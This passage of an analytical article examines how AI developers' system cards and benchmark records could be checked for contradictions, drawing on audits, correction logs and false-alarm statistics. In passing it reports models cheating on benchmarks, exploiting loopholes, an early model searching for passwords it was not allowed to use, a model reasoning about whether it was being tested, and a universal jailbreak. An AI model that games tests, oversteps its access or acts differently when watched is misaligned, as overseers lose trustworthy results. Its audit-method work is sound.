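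The collection keeps conflicting results because both may be valid. For example, LLaMA 65B has scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from two different evaluation harnesses. Results for the same measure can also differ because they use different units. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower values are better. Batzner and colleagues report a perplexity for Llama-2-7B of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word. Both values come from the same predictions on the same text, but a checker that compared them using only the label "perplexity" would report a contradiction.

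Most records lack the details needed to explain such differences. By May 2026, the collection had more than 200,000 results from 31 source formats. When each format counts equally, 23% of records include the temperature and 27% include the platform the model ran on. When each record counts equally, about 2% include the platform.

The format could also store the scores from a single system card, with one record per mention, so that software could compare them.

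### Linking names to models and benchmarks

Reuel and colleagues used these records for Evaluation Cards, the tool whose preprint gives conflicting numbers of interviews. Before comparing two scores, the tool has to determine whether they refer to the same model and test. The model name may be "gpt-4" in one source, "gpt-4-0613" in another and "OpenAI GPT-4" in a third.

The tool first looks for the exact name in a table of known aliases. If that fails, it ignores capitalization and punctuation, so that "MMLU-Pro" matches "mmlu pro". It then tries removing a few known suffixes. If nothing matches, it keeps the original name and marks it for a person to review.

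It also records which part of a benchmark a score refers to. For example, it records "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" as an accuracy score on the advanced-math part of the MATH-500 benchmark, reported by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Two scores can differ because they refer to different parts of a benchmark, just as they can differ because the harnesses were different.

To test the matching, Reuel and colleagues sampled 200 names of each type and checked the results by hand. The tool was right for 98.3% of models, 86.7% of metrics (ways of scoring a test) and 77.4% of benchmarks. None of these percentages is possible with 200 names, since each name counts for half a percentage point. This check is the GRIM test from Pleunes's thesis, applied to percentages. The researchers may have excluded some names, but they don't mention doing so.

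A comparison needs all three matches to be right. If the errors were independent, this would be the case for

0.983 × 0.774 × 0.867 ≈ 66%

of results. The real share could be higher, because the most common names are probably the easiest to match. But the researchers also refined their matching rules on the whole collection, including the names they later sampled, so the tool may do worse on a new system card.

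Benchmark names can confuse people too. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, and Anthropic has its own internal version. On April 8, 2026, a day after publishing its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reworded one section to distinguish the internal version from the public one. Software that matched the two by name would have compared scores from different indexes.

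### When reporters disagree

Evaluation Cards flags a group of scores for the same model, benchmark and metric if

(highest score − lowest score) / (length of the scale) > 0.05.

On a scale from 0 to 100, this means a gap of more than five points. The tool applies this rule to scores that one organization obtained with different settings and to scores from different organizations. GPT-5's MATH-500 scores, for example, range from 84.7% to 98.9% across three organizations.

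The threshold is the same for every benchmark and doesn't account for chance. Suppose a model can answer 80% of a large pool of questions, and two testers each draw 100 questions at random. Their scores will differ by more than five points about a third of the time, even if neither tester makes a mistake. The threshold would also be far too loose for checking a single system card, where errors can be as small as the one in the Opus 4.6 card, whose MMMU-Pro score Anthropic corrected by a tenth of a point.

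Disagreements between organizations are rarely visible, because 98.2% of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs in the collection have scores from only one party. About 900 pairs have scores from several parties, and 7.2% of these contain a gap above the threshold. The researchers also report a rate of 51.9%, which covers only the 181 groups in which several organizations reported the same metric. They present the two rates as equivalent, but the denominators are very different, presumably because most of the 900 pairs have no metric that the tool could compare.

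The 181 groups are a tiny and probably unrepresentative part of the collection, so the 51.9% doesn't mean that half of all published scores fail an independent check. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, 166 models have scores from at least two organizations, and the tool found a gap above the threshold for only six of them.

One of those six is Llama 3.2, for which Hugging Face reported 20.9% and the testing organization Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the two may have tested different models that the tool treated as one. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge the same risk for benchmarks. The tool can create false disagreements by merging two different benchmarks, or hide real ones by splitting one benchmark in two.

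The example also conflicts with the paper's printed formula, which groups reporters by type (developer, third party or collaboration) and compares scores only between types. Hugging Face and Arcadia Impact are both third parties, so the formula wouldn't flag their disagreement. The software probably compares organizations, as the main text suggests, but readers can't confirm this from the paper.

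### What the missing fields show

Evaluation Cards found that 96.5% of its 50,461 records lack at least one field needed to repeat the test. Each record is one combination of model, benchmark and metric. For most benchmarks, the only required fields are the temperature and the maximum answer length. Tests of agents also require the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. The last two are missing from every record of an agent test.

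Developers seem to document benchmark results less completely than outsiders do. For 180 model-benchmark pairs with results from both, the outsiders' records contained an average of 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers' records contained none.

However, a field can be missing from the collection even though the developer published it. For example, a volunteer may have copied a score from a leaderboard that omits the temperature, while the developer's system card gives it in a footnote. Reuel and colleagues argue, correctly, that any tool drawing on the same sources would have the same gaps, but this doesn't show what the original cards contain. The 96.5% measures how much information reached the collection, so studying system cards would require reading them directly.

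A second finding, that the median benchmark is only 10.7% documented (3 of 28 fields), has a similar problem. Many of the fields come from a description that a language model writes from the benchmark's papers and web pages, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks have one. Among the benchmarks used to test GPT-5, those with a description score 93% and the rest score 11%. The low median therefore mostly reflects missing descriptions, not how well the benchmarks' creators documented their work.

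Reuel and colleagues also suggest that developers could use the tool before publication, for instance to check that the overall score for a group of benchmarks matches the individual scores. They don't report trying this consistency check.

### Undisclosed changes in safety frameworks

Evaluation Cards compares what different organizations report. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a September preprint, compares successive versions of safety frameworks, in which developers set out how they will test for catastrophic risks and what they will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. Zhu excludes system cards because they describe a model at one point in time.

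The study covers twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven developers. For each commitment in the older version, Zhu looked for its counterpart in the newer one and recorded whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated it. New commitments counted as additions. A change was material if it altered, for example, the scope of a commitment, the threshold that triggers it or how binding it is. Zhu then checked whether a reader could have learned of the change from the developer's changelog or announcement.

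For four of the pairs, all from xAI, there was no such account. The other eight pairs contained 392 material changes:

| What the developer's account revealed | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The change and its direction | 140 | 36% |
| Only which commitment or type of commitment had changed | 134 | 34% |
| Nothing about the change | 118 | 30% |

Zhu's headline figure of 64% combines the last two rows. The 30% figure is more comparable to an ordinary omission. Both figures depend on how finely one divides the text, because a developer that describes a change to a whole section may leave out several individual commitments. When Zhu counted sections instead of individual commitments, the figures fell to 49% and 20%.

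Developers failed to fully identify 70% of the changes that weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. For example, Google DeepMind had defined a threshold partly as AI doubling the pace of research relative to 2020–2024. It replaced this with a vaguer comparison to "historical rates", while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

Zhu's audit uses language models more thoroughly than any of the others, and its error checks are unusually detailed. A Claude model made the first classifications and had to support each one with quotations, which Zhu verified against the documents. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 classifications. Three more runs of the model revealed disagreements over 249, and Zhu re-examined them all. New instances of the model also classified those 249 without seeing the earlier answers, and two other Claude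 models classified a sample of 50.

The models agreed closely on which changes were material. They agreed less on whether the developer had disclosed a change. The last two models' agreement with the final classifications scored 0.59 and 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Both scores are below 0.667, a common minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions. Most of the disputes were over whether a general remark in a changelog was specific enough to count as disclosure. A checker faces a similar decision with Anthropic's two descriptions of Mythos 5.1's safeguards.

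Zhu acknowledges that no other person independently classified the changes. All the models came from one company and followed Zhu's instructions, so their agreement could reflect a shared mistake. On the sample of 50, however, the two other models produced headline rates of 52% and 55%, compared with 58% under Zhu's classifications, so the broad result doesn't depend on one model.

The preprint has errors of its own. Zhu writes that the first review worked against the headline finding because it moved 46 changes from "silent" to "partially announced". But the 64% includes both categories, so the move lowered only the 30%. Zhu also counts nine versions of Anthropic's framework, which makes eight revisions, but twice refers to seven.

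### One system card read by people

Six researchers at Simula's Centre for AI Security and Safety studied Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and compared it with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Their published summary doesn't mention using software to find problems.

Their strongest criticism is that Anthropic reported declines in safety under a reassuring headline. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 was more likely to compromise safety research, that the model and its safeguards had become worse at blocking prompt injections (malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads), and that the model's handling of self-harm risks had declined. The summary doesn't quote the headline, so readers can't tell from it whether Anthropic contradicted itself or merely chose a flattering emphasis.

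Simula also objects to a safeguard that reduces the model's performance on some advanced tasks without an explicit notice to the user. But the reviewers credit Anthropic with disclosing more than OpenAI and Google about contamination and about how its models compare with competitors'. They found similar safety declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and regard the problem as industry-wide. Anthropic doesn't appear to have responded publicly.

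Few people have time to read a system card closely. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the card's length as 319 pages and skims the parts that had changed little since earlier cards. An outdated figure could easily remain in those parts from one card to the next.

### The search for a direct study

These audits examine whether information is present, whether scores from different sources are comparable, or how a document has changed. None measures how often a system card contradicts itself, and a single search of the preprint server arXiv on December 4, 2026, found no study that does. The search could have missed a study published elsewhere, and developers may check for contradictions privately.

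The closest match, *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026), studied a different kind of document. It looked for contradictions in OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave. Its system, VeriSpec, extracts each rule along with its context and groups rules that concern related behavior and have the same level of authority. A language model then looks for conflicts within each group. The grouping matters because the 405 extracted rules form 81,810 possible pairs.

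The researchers confirmed five inconsistencies and reported them to OpenAI, which responded positively and began discussing them internally. VeriSpec's precision was 38.5%, which implies that it raised 13 flags, eight of them false. The run cost about $56, or $11.12 per confirmed inconsistency. VeriSpec found more confirmed inconsistencies, with higher precision, than any of the five other methods the researchers tried.

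That precision is less than half of what Bianchi and colleagues measured for GPT-5 on machine-learning papers, but 13 flags are too few for a reliable comparison. The tasks also differ. Two rules conflict only if some situation would require a model to follow both, and people can disagree about whether such a situation exists. An inconsistency between two totals for the same test run is easier to confirm, and a system card contains far more figures than the Model Spec.

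## How a check of a system card would run

Nobody seems to have published a checker made for system cards, but most of the parts exist. Skepthical and Pleunes's thesis show how a model can pick out numbers and leave the arithmetic to code, and Every Eval Ever offers a format for storing scores. A full check would run in this order:

1. Save the exact version of the card.
2. Read its text, tables and charts.
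3. Turn each numerical claim into a record.
4. Group the records that describe the same quantity.
5. Apply fixed rules to each group.
6. Have an LLM checker compare the prose with the tables, and the conclusions with the results.
7. Try to refute each flag.
8. Pass the remaining flags to a person.

### Saving and reading the card

Developers edit their cards after publication. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' documents, detected an edit to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card, a web page, on September 2, 2026. OpenAI had only swapped some links to its blog posts. ConductAtlas also compared versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 card saved on July 8 and July 14, and counted 251 modified sentences. Most of the changes seem to be to spacing, punctuation and page numbers. ConductAtlas singles out only one update, which concerns BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information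 on the web.

The checker should save a copy of the card, along with the date and a hash. A hash is a string of characters computed from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a completely different hash. Comparing hashes lets a critic and a developer confirm that they are discussing the same document. Anthropic's original card for Claude Opus 4.6 and two corrected versions have separate web addresses, and a complaint about the MMMU-Pro score of 70.7% would be correct only for the original.

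Reading the card is harder when results appear only in a chart. In October 2026, OpenAI published an addendum to its card for GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), OpenAI wrote that on all six measures, the updated model makes more factual errors than the version from three weeks earlier but fewer than its August predecessor. The rates appear only in a chart, so software checking this claim would have to estimate the height of each bar and make twelve comparisons. It should mark those numbers as estimates and save an image of the chart, because a person may have to look at it later.

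### One record per claim

Each record holds the score, the page it came from and everything a reader needs to know before comparing it with another score. These two are for Claude Opus 4.6:

| Field | One score | Another score |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Checkpoint | Final | Final |
| Benchmark | BrowseComp | BrowseComp |
| Subset | All questions | All questions |
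| Metric | Share correct, higher is better | Share correct, higher is better |
| Harness | One agent | Several agents |
| Safeguards | Blank | Blank |
| Number of trials | Blank | Blank |
| Score | 83.73% | 86.57% |
| Page | Section starting on 39 | Section starting on 40 |

Without the harness field, a checker would flag these scores as a contradiction.

The other fields prevent similar mistakes. For many of the dangerous-capability tests in the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic reports the highest-scoring checkpoint's results, so those scores may be higher than the released model's. Model names can differ by one digit. Zvi's *AI #195* lists GPT-6.2 Astra among the new models of November 2026, and software that ignored the ".2" would merge it with September's GPT-6 Astra. A benchmark can also have several test sets. Anthropic had to replace a chart of ARC-AGI-1 results in its Claude Opus 4.5 card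 because the chart showed scores on the public set instead of the semi-private one.

The metric field needs to state whether higher or lower scores are better. In its card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) reports that Mythos 5 had the lowest, and therefore best, result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark. The same card shows why the safeguards field matters. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, but when Fable's safeguards detect a cybersecurity request, they pass it to the older Opus 4.8, so Fable's cybersecurity scores are close to those of Opus 4.8 and far below those of Mythos.

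When a setting is blank, the checker should probably still compare the scores and phrase any flag as a question about the missing setting. It will then compare some scores from different tests, but if it treated blanks as mismatches, it would miss contradictions between scores whose settings the developer didn't give. Batzner and colleagues record a missing setting as missing rather than fill in a default value, which could make two different tests look identical.

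### Rules that need only arithmetic

Once the records are in groups, ordinary code can apply the fixed rules. The examples marked with an asterisk are invented.

| Rule | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Parts must add up to the whole | 61% of replies safe, 27% partly safe, 14% unsafe* | The total is 102%. Flag. |
| A stated difference must match the scores | A fall from 27.2 to 22.8, described as "4.4%"* | The fall is 4.4 points, or 16%. Flag. |
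| A stated ratio must match the scores | Replies shortened from 3,361 to 2,970 characters, "about 12%" | 391 / 3,361 = 11.6%. Pass. |
| A percentage must match its count | 7 of 40 attempts, given as 18.5%* | 7 / 40 = 17.5%. Flag. |
| A ranking must match the scores | "Highest of the three", with 71.2 against 70.8 and 71.9* | It is second. Flag. |
| A chart's labels must match its bars | A model described as the most honest has the tallest bar, at 80.0%, on an axis labeled "dishonesty rate"* | The label or the description is wrong. Flag. |

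The scores in the second row are the real results of the earlier and later Luna versions on the harder part of HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health questions, as reported by Infobae. The "4.4%" is invented. The reply lengths are also from the Luna addendum. The 80.0% in the last row is Claude Mythos Preview's result on questions that contain a false premise. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of reader's notes on that model's card, gives it as an honesty rate, compared with 76.0% for Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5. If the axis were labeled "dishonesty", the same three bars would make the most honest model look like the least honest.

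Each rule has to allow for rounding. Three percentages rounded to whole numbers can add up to 99, 100 or 101, but not 102. The difference between two rounded numbers can be off by one in the last digit. For example, 80.64 and 70.56 round to 80.6 and 70.6, which are 10.0 apart, but the true difference of 10.08 rounds to 10.1. A checker that doesn't allow for this will flag many correct differences.

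A checker can sometimes work out how many questions a test has from the percentages reported for it. In March 2026, Anthropic found three BrowseComp answers that Opus 4.6 had reached in unintended ways, marked them wrong, and lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. Three questions are therefore worth 0.24 percentage points, or between 0.23 and 0.25 before rounding, so the test must have between 1,200 and 1,304 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost nine answers and 0.71 points, according to its system card, which narrows the range to between 1,250 and 1,285. Only six numbers in that range allow a score of 83.97%, and of those, only 1,266 also allows the 86.81% that Opus 4.6 scored with several agents.

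With 1,266 questions, all eight published scores correspond to a whole number of correct answers:

| Model and setup | Original score | Corrected score | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, one agent | 83.97% | 83.73% | 1,063, then 1,060 |
| Opus 4.6, several agents | 86.81% | 86.57% | 1,099, then 1,096 |
| Sonnet 4.6, one agent | 74.72% | 74.01% | 946, then 937 |
| Sonnet 4.6, several agents | 82.62% | 82.07% | 1,046, then 1,039 |

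The second row also agrees with Anthropic's account of the correction. Anthropic found 11 suspect answers in that run and repeated those questions with the leaks blocked. Opus 4.6 got eight of them right again, so its number of correct answers fell by three.

The numbers pass, and the check is demanding because only about one in eight percentages with two decimals is possible on a test of 1,266 questions. The rule would have caught 83.37% mistyped for 83.73%, since 1,055 correct answers give 83.33% and 1,056 give 83.41%. With one decimal, every percentage is possible, so the rule is useless. It also fails if the developer averages several runs, which is one reason to record the number of trials.

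### A table from the Mythos Preview card

Anthropic published its system card for Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. The notes website jc-aiwiki has a copy of the card's main results, shown here with an extra column for Mythos Preview's lead over the best of the other three models. All scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
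| SWE-bench Verified | 93.9 | 80.8 | – | 80.6 | 13.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 77.8 | 53.4 | 57.7 | 54.2 | 20.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 87.3 | 77.8 | – | – | 9.5 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 59.0 | 27.1 | – | – | 31.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 82 | 65.4 | 75.1 | 68.5 | 6.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 94.5 | 91.3 | 92.8 | 94.3 | 0.2 |
| MMMLU | 92.7 | 91.1 | – | 92.6–93.6 | unclear |
| USAMO 2026 | 97.6 | 66.2 | 95.2 | 74.4 | 2.4 |
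| GraphWalks | 80.0 | 38.7 | 21.4 | – | 41.3 |
| HLE, no tools | 56.8 | 40.0 | 39.8 | 44.4 | 12.4 |
| HLE, with tools | 64.7 | 53.1 | 52.1 | 51.4 | 11.6 |
| CharXiv, no tools | 86.1 | 69.1 | – | – | 17.0 |
| CharXiv, with tools | 93.2 | 84.7 | – | – | 8.5 |
| OSWorld | 79.6 | 72.7 | 75.0 | – | 4.6 |

In the abstract, Anthropic describes "a striking leap in scores on many evaluation benchmarks". The claim is vague, but the table supports it. Mythos Preview beats Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous top model, in all 14 rows and by more than ten points in nine.

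Checking the rankings also turns up no error. Mythos Preview leads in 13 rows. In the MMMLU row, Gemini's score is a range that includes Mythos Preview's score, so no model clearly leads. A checker that read only the lower end of the range, 92.6, would wrongly give Mythos Preview the lead.

R&D World's *Mythos leads 17 of 18 published comparisons* (2026) can serve as an outside check. Its count draws on the same table and on other sections of the card. It reports a median lead of 13.1 points where Mythos Preview is ahead, while the median of the 13 leads above is 11.6. Both medians can be right, but if the 17 leads include these 13, each of the other four must be at least 13.1 points. A careful reviewer would look up those four leads before accepting either median.

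One number looks out of date. The table gives Opus 4.6 a score of 53.1% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very difficult questions. Anthropic had lowered this score to 53.0% on February 17, seven weeks before the Mythos Preview card came out, after finding three more cases of cheating. jc-aiwiki may have miscopied the score, or Anthropic may have run the test again, so the next step is to check the PDF. If the PDF also has 53.1%, someone probably copied the score from an old version of the Opus 4.6 card.

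The change would increase Mythos Preview's lead from 11.6 to 11.7 points, which hardly matters. But no other number in the table conflicts with 53.1%, so a checker could find the error only by comparing the two cards. Whenever a developer corrects a score, it should search its other documents for the old one. The same search would help with names. Anthropic changed every "OSWorld" in the Opus 4.6 card to "OSWorld-Verified", but the copied table still has "OSWorld".

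### Comparing words with results

An LLM checker has to compare conclusions that contain no numbers, because fixed rules can't. In the executive summary of the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card, Anthropic writes that its overall assessment of alignment risk "remains that risk is low", but in the later summary of findings it writes that the risk of serious harm from misaligned actions by its models "remains very low". It also describes a different risk in that later summary as "low but still not negligible", which suggests that it distinguishes between "low" and "very low".

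The "low" in the executive summary was probably careless wording. The summary could be using "alignment risk" in a broader sense, but six weeks later Anthropic wrote in its card for Claude Opus 5 that it had assessed Fable 5 as posing "very low alignment risk". The error wasn't self-serving, because it made the model sound slightly more dangerous than Anthropic thought it was. It is still worth reporting, because some readers will see only the executive summary.

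An LLM checker can also use arithmetic to check a claim made in a sentence. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 gave more correct and more incorrect answers than Mythos 5 on factual questions it had to answer from memory, and that its net score was slightly lower. If the net score is correct answers minus incorrect ones, the number of incorrect answers must have increased by more than the number of correct ones. The LLM would find the relevant rows, and code would do the subtraction.

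Some conclusions depend on whether a difference is larger than chance would explain. Luna's score on MentalHealthBench, OpenAI's test of how models handle mental health situations, fell from 51.73 to 48.68, and Infobae gives a standard error of about 0.97 for the new score. If the old score has the same standard error and the two are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.97² + 0.97²) ≈ 1.37,

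and the fall of 3.05 points is 2.2 times that. A gap this large in either direction would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If OpenAI had described the two versions as equally good, a checker should have flagged it.

The LLM checker should be given specific comparisons to make. Alharbi's models found nearly twice as many planted errors when he told them to compare abstracts with tables. For a system card, the software could take each sentence of the executive summary, retrieve the section it summarizes and check whether the two agree on the number, the direction of the change and how certain the developer is.

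### Trying to refute each flag

The software should look for an innocent explanation before a person sees a flag. The method that Zubeldia and colleagues used to judge numerical flags would also work here. A separate model call confirms that the numbers appear in the document before the program runs its calculation, which removes flags based on misread or invented numbers. The judging models could also rule a flag "ambiguous". A system-card checker should pass ambiguous flags to a person, since many useful flags will be ambiguous.

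When two scores disagree, the most common innocent explanation is probably that they come from different tests. In 2026, three organizations published results that seem to contradict each other, but checking one field of the record resolves the contradiction.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can complete a simulated attack on a company's network. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes a 32-step simulation that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts in April and 6 of 10 in May, when AISI tested a newer checkpoint. With only 10 attempts per checkpoint, chance could also explain the difference. If the nine successes were distributed at random among the 20 attempts, the two checkpoints would differ by three or more successes about 37% of the time. The results therefore don't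 contradict each other, and they are only weak evidence that the newer checkpoint was better.

In September, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 99.9%. The harness field explains the difference. The lower score comes from the foundation's standard harness, which it uses to compare models from different developers. The higher score comes from a harness that uses OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in memory. If a system card gave only the higher score next to other models' scores on the standard harness, the comparison would be unfair even though each number was correct.

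METR, a research organization that tests AI models, published three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol in June. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate can change a lot depending on whether an attempt that exploited a loophole is counted as a success, counted as a failure or left out. The field to check is therefore the metric, and it has to include how METR scored the attempts. If it had only "50% time horizon", the three values would look like they contradicted each other.

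A person then judges the remaining flags. For each one, they need both passages, images of the pages, the two records, any calculation and the innocent explanations that the software has already ruled out, so that they don't have to search a 200-page PDF to understand the flag.

### Changelogs as an answer key

Developers' own corrections could show whether such a checker works. Anthropic lists corrections at the front of its cards, and several of them concern errors that a reader could in principle have noticed:

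| Card | What Anthropic corrected | What a checker would need |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | A chart with scores from the wrong test set | Text that names the right set |
| Opus 4.6 | An MMMU-Pro score, from 70.7% to 70.6% | Another mention of the score |
| Opus 4.6 | An HLE score, from 53.1% to 53.0% | Records of the test |
| Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | BrowseComp scores | Records of the tests |
| Mythos Preview | A quote that came from Opus 4.6 | Records of the conversation |
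| Opus 4.8 | A token limit that should have been unlimited | Another description of the test |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | "Mythos" instead of "Fable" on charts in three sections | The text around the charts |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The setting at which Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench | Scores for each setting |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | A wrong description of a chart | The chart |

The wrong names on the charts are the errors most relevant to a consistency check. Anthropic had promised to note clearly throughout the card whether it had tested Fable or Mythos. Two days after publication, it had to change the name on charts in three sections. A checker might have caught the wrong names by comparing the charts with the surrounding text. That would have helped readers, because the name indicates whether the safeguards were on.

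To use these errors as a test, a researcher would run the checker on the original card and again on the corrected one. A flag would count as a detection if it appears for the original but not for the corrected card. Anthropic's original card for Sonnet 4.6 is available, as are the original Opus 4.6 card and a version of it with corrections up to February 10. The researcher would have to remove the changelog from the corrected card, since the checker could otherwise copy the answers from it. Ideally, the checker would also use a model that finished training before the corrections appeared.

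The HLE and BrowseComp corrections need different treatment because Anthropic made them after improving its method of detecting cheating. The original cards may not have contradicted the old scores, so a checker that flagged one of those scores as wrong without access to the test records would be guessing. These corrections can therefore help reveal false alarms.

This would be a small test. The table has about six errors that a reader might have been able to find, all from one company's system cards and all already noticed by someone. A researcher would have to plant more errors to estimate recall reliably. But the errors in the table are real, and a checker that missed all of them would be hard to recommend.

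### What passes undetected

A wrong number can pass every rule. Before the March correction, the BrowseComp score for Opus 4.6 was 83.97%, which matches 1,063 correct answers out of 1,266, but three of those answers shouldn't have counted. Anthropic found the problem by examining how the model had reached its answers.

Comparing one page with another also can't settle some claims about safeguards. Transformer reports that AISI took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, meaning a way of getting around its safeguards for many different requests. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that the final version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak in its external testing campaigns. This may well be true, but AISI wasn't able to verify it.

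The rules can't check a test that the developer leaves out, because there is no record to compare. According to jc-aiwiki, Anthropic left a benchmark out of the Mythos Preview card and explained that it couldn't be sure the questions were absent from the training data. If a developer drops a benchmark without mentioning it, software that also has the previous card could easily list it as missing, but couldn't tell whether the developer had a good reason.

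Poor test design is the hardest of these problems to detect, because a developer can accurately report the results of a bad test. Early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes took reckless actions, such as searching for passwords they weren't supposed to use. jc-aiwiki reports that Anthropic didn't know how serious this was when it first let its staff use the model, because its automated tests poorly imitated the long sessions on networked computers in which the behavior occurred. In about 29% of the transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioral tests, the final model also privately considered whether it was being tested. A checker could confirm that the card states the 29% figure consistently, but someone who understands the tests has to judge how far to trust the other results.

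## False alarms and hours of human checking

A person has to judge every flag that the software doesn't refute on its own. The time this takes depends on the number of flags, the share that are false and how long each one takes to settle. Nobody seems to have measured any of these for system cards, so the estimates below combine assumed error rates with checking times from similar work.

### From error rates to flags

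Precision depends on the base rate *b*, the recall *r* and the false-alarm rate *f*:

precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

The table applies this to an invented card with 1,000 checkable claims and a checker that finds 60% of the errors.

| Base rate | False-alarm rate | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1% | 1.2 | 10.0 | 11% |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 1.2 | 1.0 | 55% |
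| 1% | 1% | 6.0 | 9.9 | 38% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 6.0 | 1.0 | 86% |
| 5% | 1% | 30.0 | 9.5 | 76% |
| 5% | 0.1% | 30.0 | 1.0 | 97% |

If 1% of 1,000 claims are wrong, the checker finds six of the ten errors. It also raises about ten false flags if its false-alarm rate is 1%, or about one if the rate is 0.1%.

The ratio of true to false flags separates the document from the checker:

true flags / false flags = [*b* / (1 − *b*)] × [*r* / *f*].

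A checker affects precision only through *r*/*f*, the ratio of its recall to its false-alarm rate, so the checker with the higher ratio has the higher precision at every base rate of errors. Whether its flags are worth reading also depends on the share of the document's claims that are wrong. If 1% are wrong, recall must be 99 times the false-alarm rate for half the flags to be true. A checker with 60% recall could then wrongly flag no more than about 0.6% of correct claims.

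### Why precision on papers doesn't carry over

The checker that Bianchi and colleagues tested on machine-learning papers had a precision of 83.2%, or about five true flags for each false one. If system cards had a tenth as many errors per claim, the same checker would raise about one true flag for every two false ones, a precision of 33%. If they had twice as many errors, its precision would be 91%. Nobody knows which error rate is closer to the truth. Developers' published corrections give only a minimum, because they cover just the errors that somebody noticed.

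The checker's recall and false-alarm rate would probably change on system cards too. Over half of its flags on papers concerned formulas and proofs, and system cards contain few of these. Cards also have many more scores that look contradictory but come from different checkpoints or harnesses, which could raise the false-alarm rate considerably.

The checker raised 4.66 flags per paper, and 16.8% of them were false, which is about 0.8 false flags per paper. If a paper has 500 checkable claims, which is a guess, these results suggest a false-alarm rate of about 0.16% per claim.

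### Citation checkers at a low base rate

Research on citation checkers shows how quickly precision falls when errors are rare. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tests whether software can tell real bibliography entries from ones with invented or wrong details. Its 2,526 entries include some with made-up conferences, some that list the wrong authors for a real paper, and some with slightly altered titles, such as "Attention Is All You Want" for "Attention Is All You Need". Twelve language models judged the entries without looking anything up. The table shows six of these models, with precision calculated for a bibliography in which 2% of entries are wrong.

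| Model | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision at 2% | Flags per true error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 16.3% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 10.7% | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 10.4% | 10 |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 4.0% | 25 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6% | 62.3% | 2.9% | 35 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 2.6% | 39 |

The best models find one true error per 6 to 10 flags, and those that flag the most find fewer than one per 35. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the highest precision of the twelve models but misses more than half of the errors. The researchers' rule-based program, bibtex-updater, does better, with one true error per four flags. They developed it alongside the test, so they treat its result as an upper bound. One passage gives its precision as about 16%, but the table gives 24.8%, which matches the formula.

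Even 2% may be too high. GPTZero, a company that detects AI-written text, found about 100 fabricated citations in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. If each paper had 50 references, about 0.04% of all references were fabricated, and Gemini 2.5 Pro would raise roughly 250 flags for each fabricated reference it found. The real rate is probably higher than 0.04%, because GPTZero may have missed some fabrications and Kim and colleagues also count milder faults, such as naming the wrong conference.

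These false-alarm rates are much higher than the 0.1% to 1% assumed for system cards, partly because the models had to give a verdict on every entry. A checker that reads a whole document and lists the errors it finds can pass over most claims without comment. If a card checker wrongly flagged 5% of correct claims, the invented card would get about 50 false flags.

A false-alarm rate can also change without anyone changing the checker. Between May and September 2026, the rate for Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 7.2% to 15.4% with the same model name, prompt and settings. Rewording the prompt changed models' rates by 10 to 37 percentage points. Anyone planning staff time around a checker would have to keep measuring its false-alarm rate.

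### Who gets the false alarms

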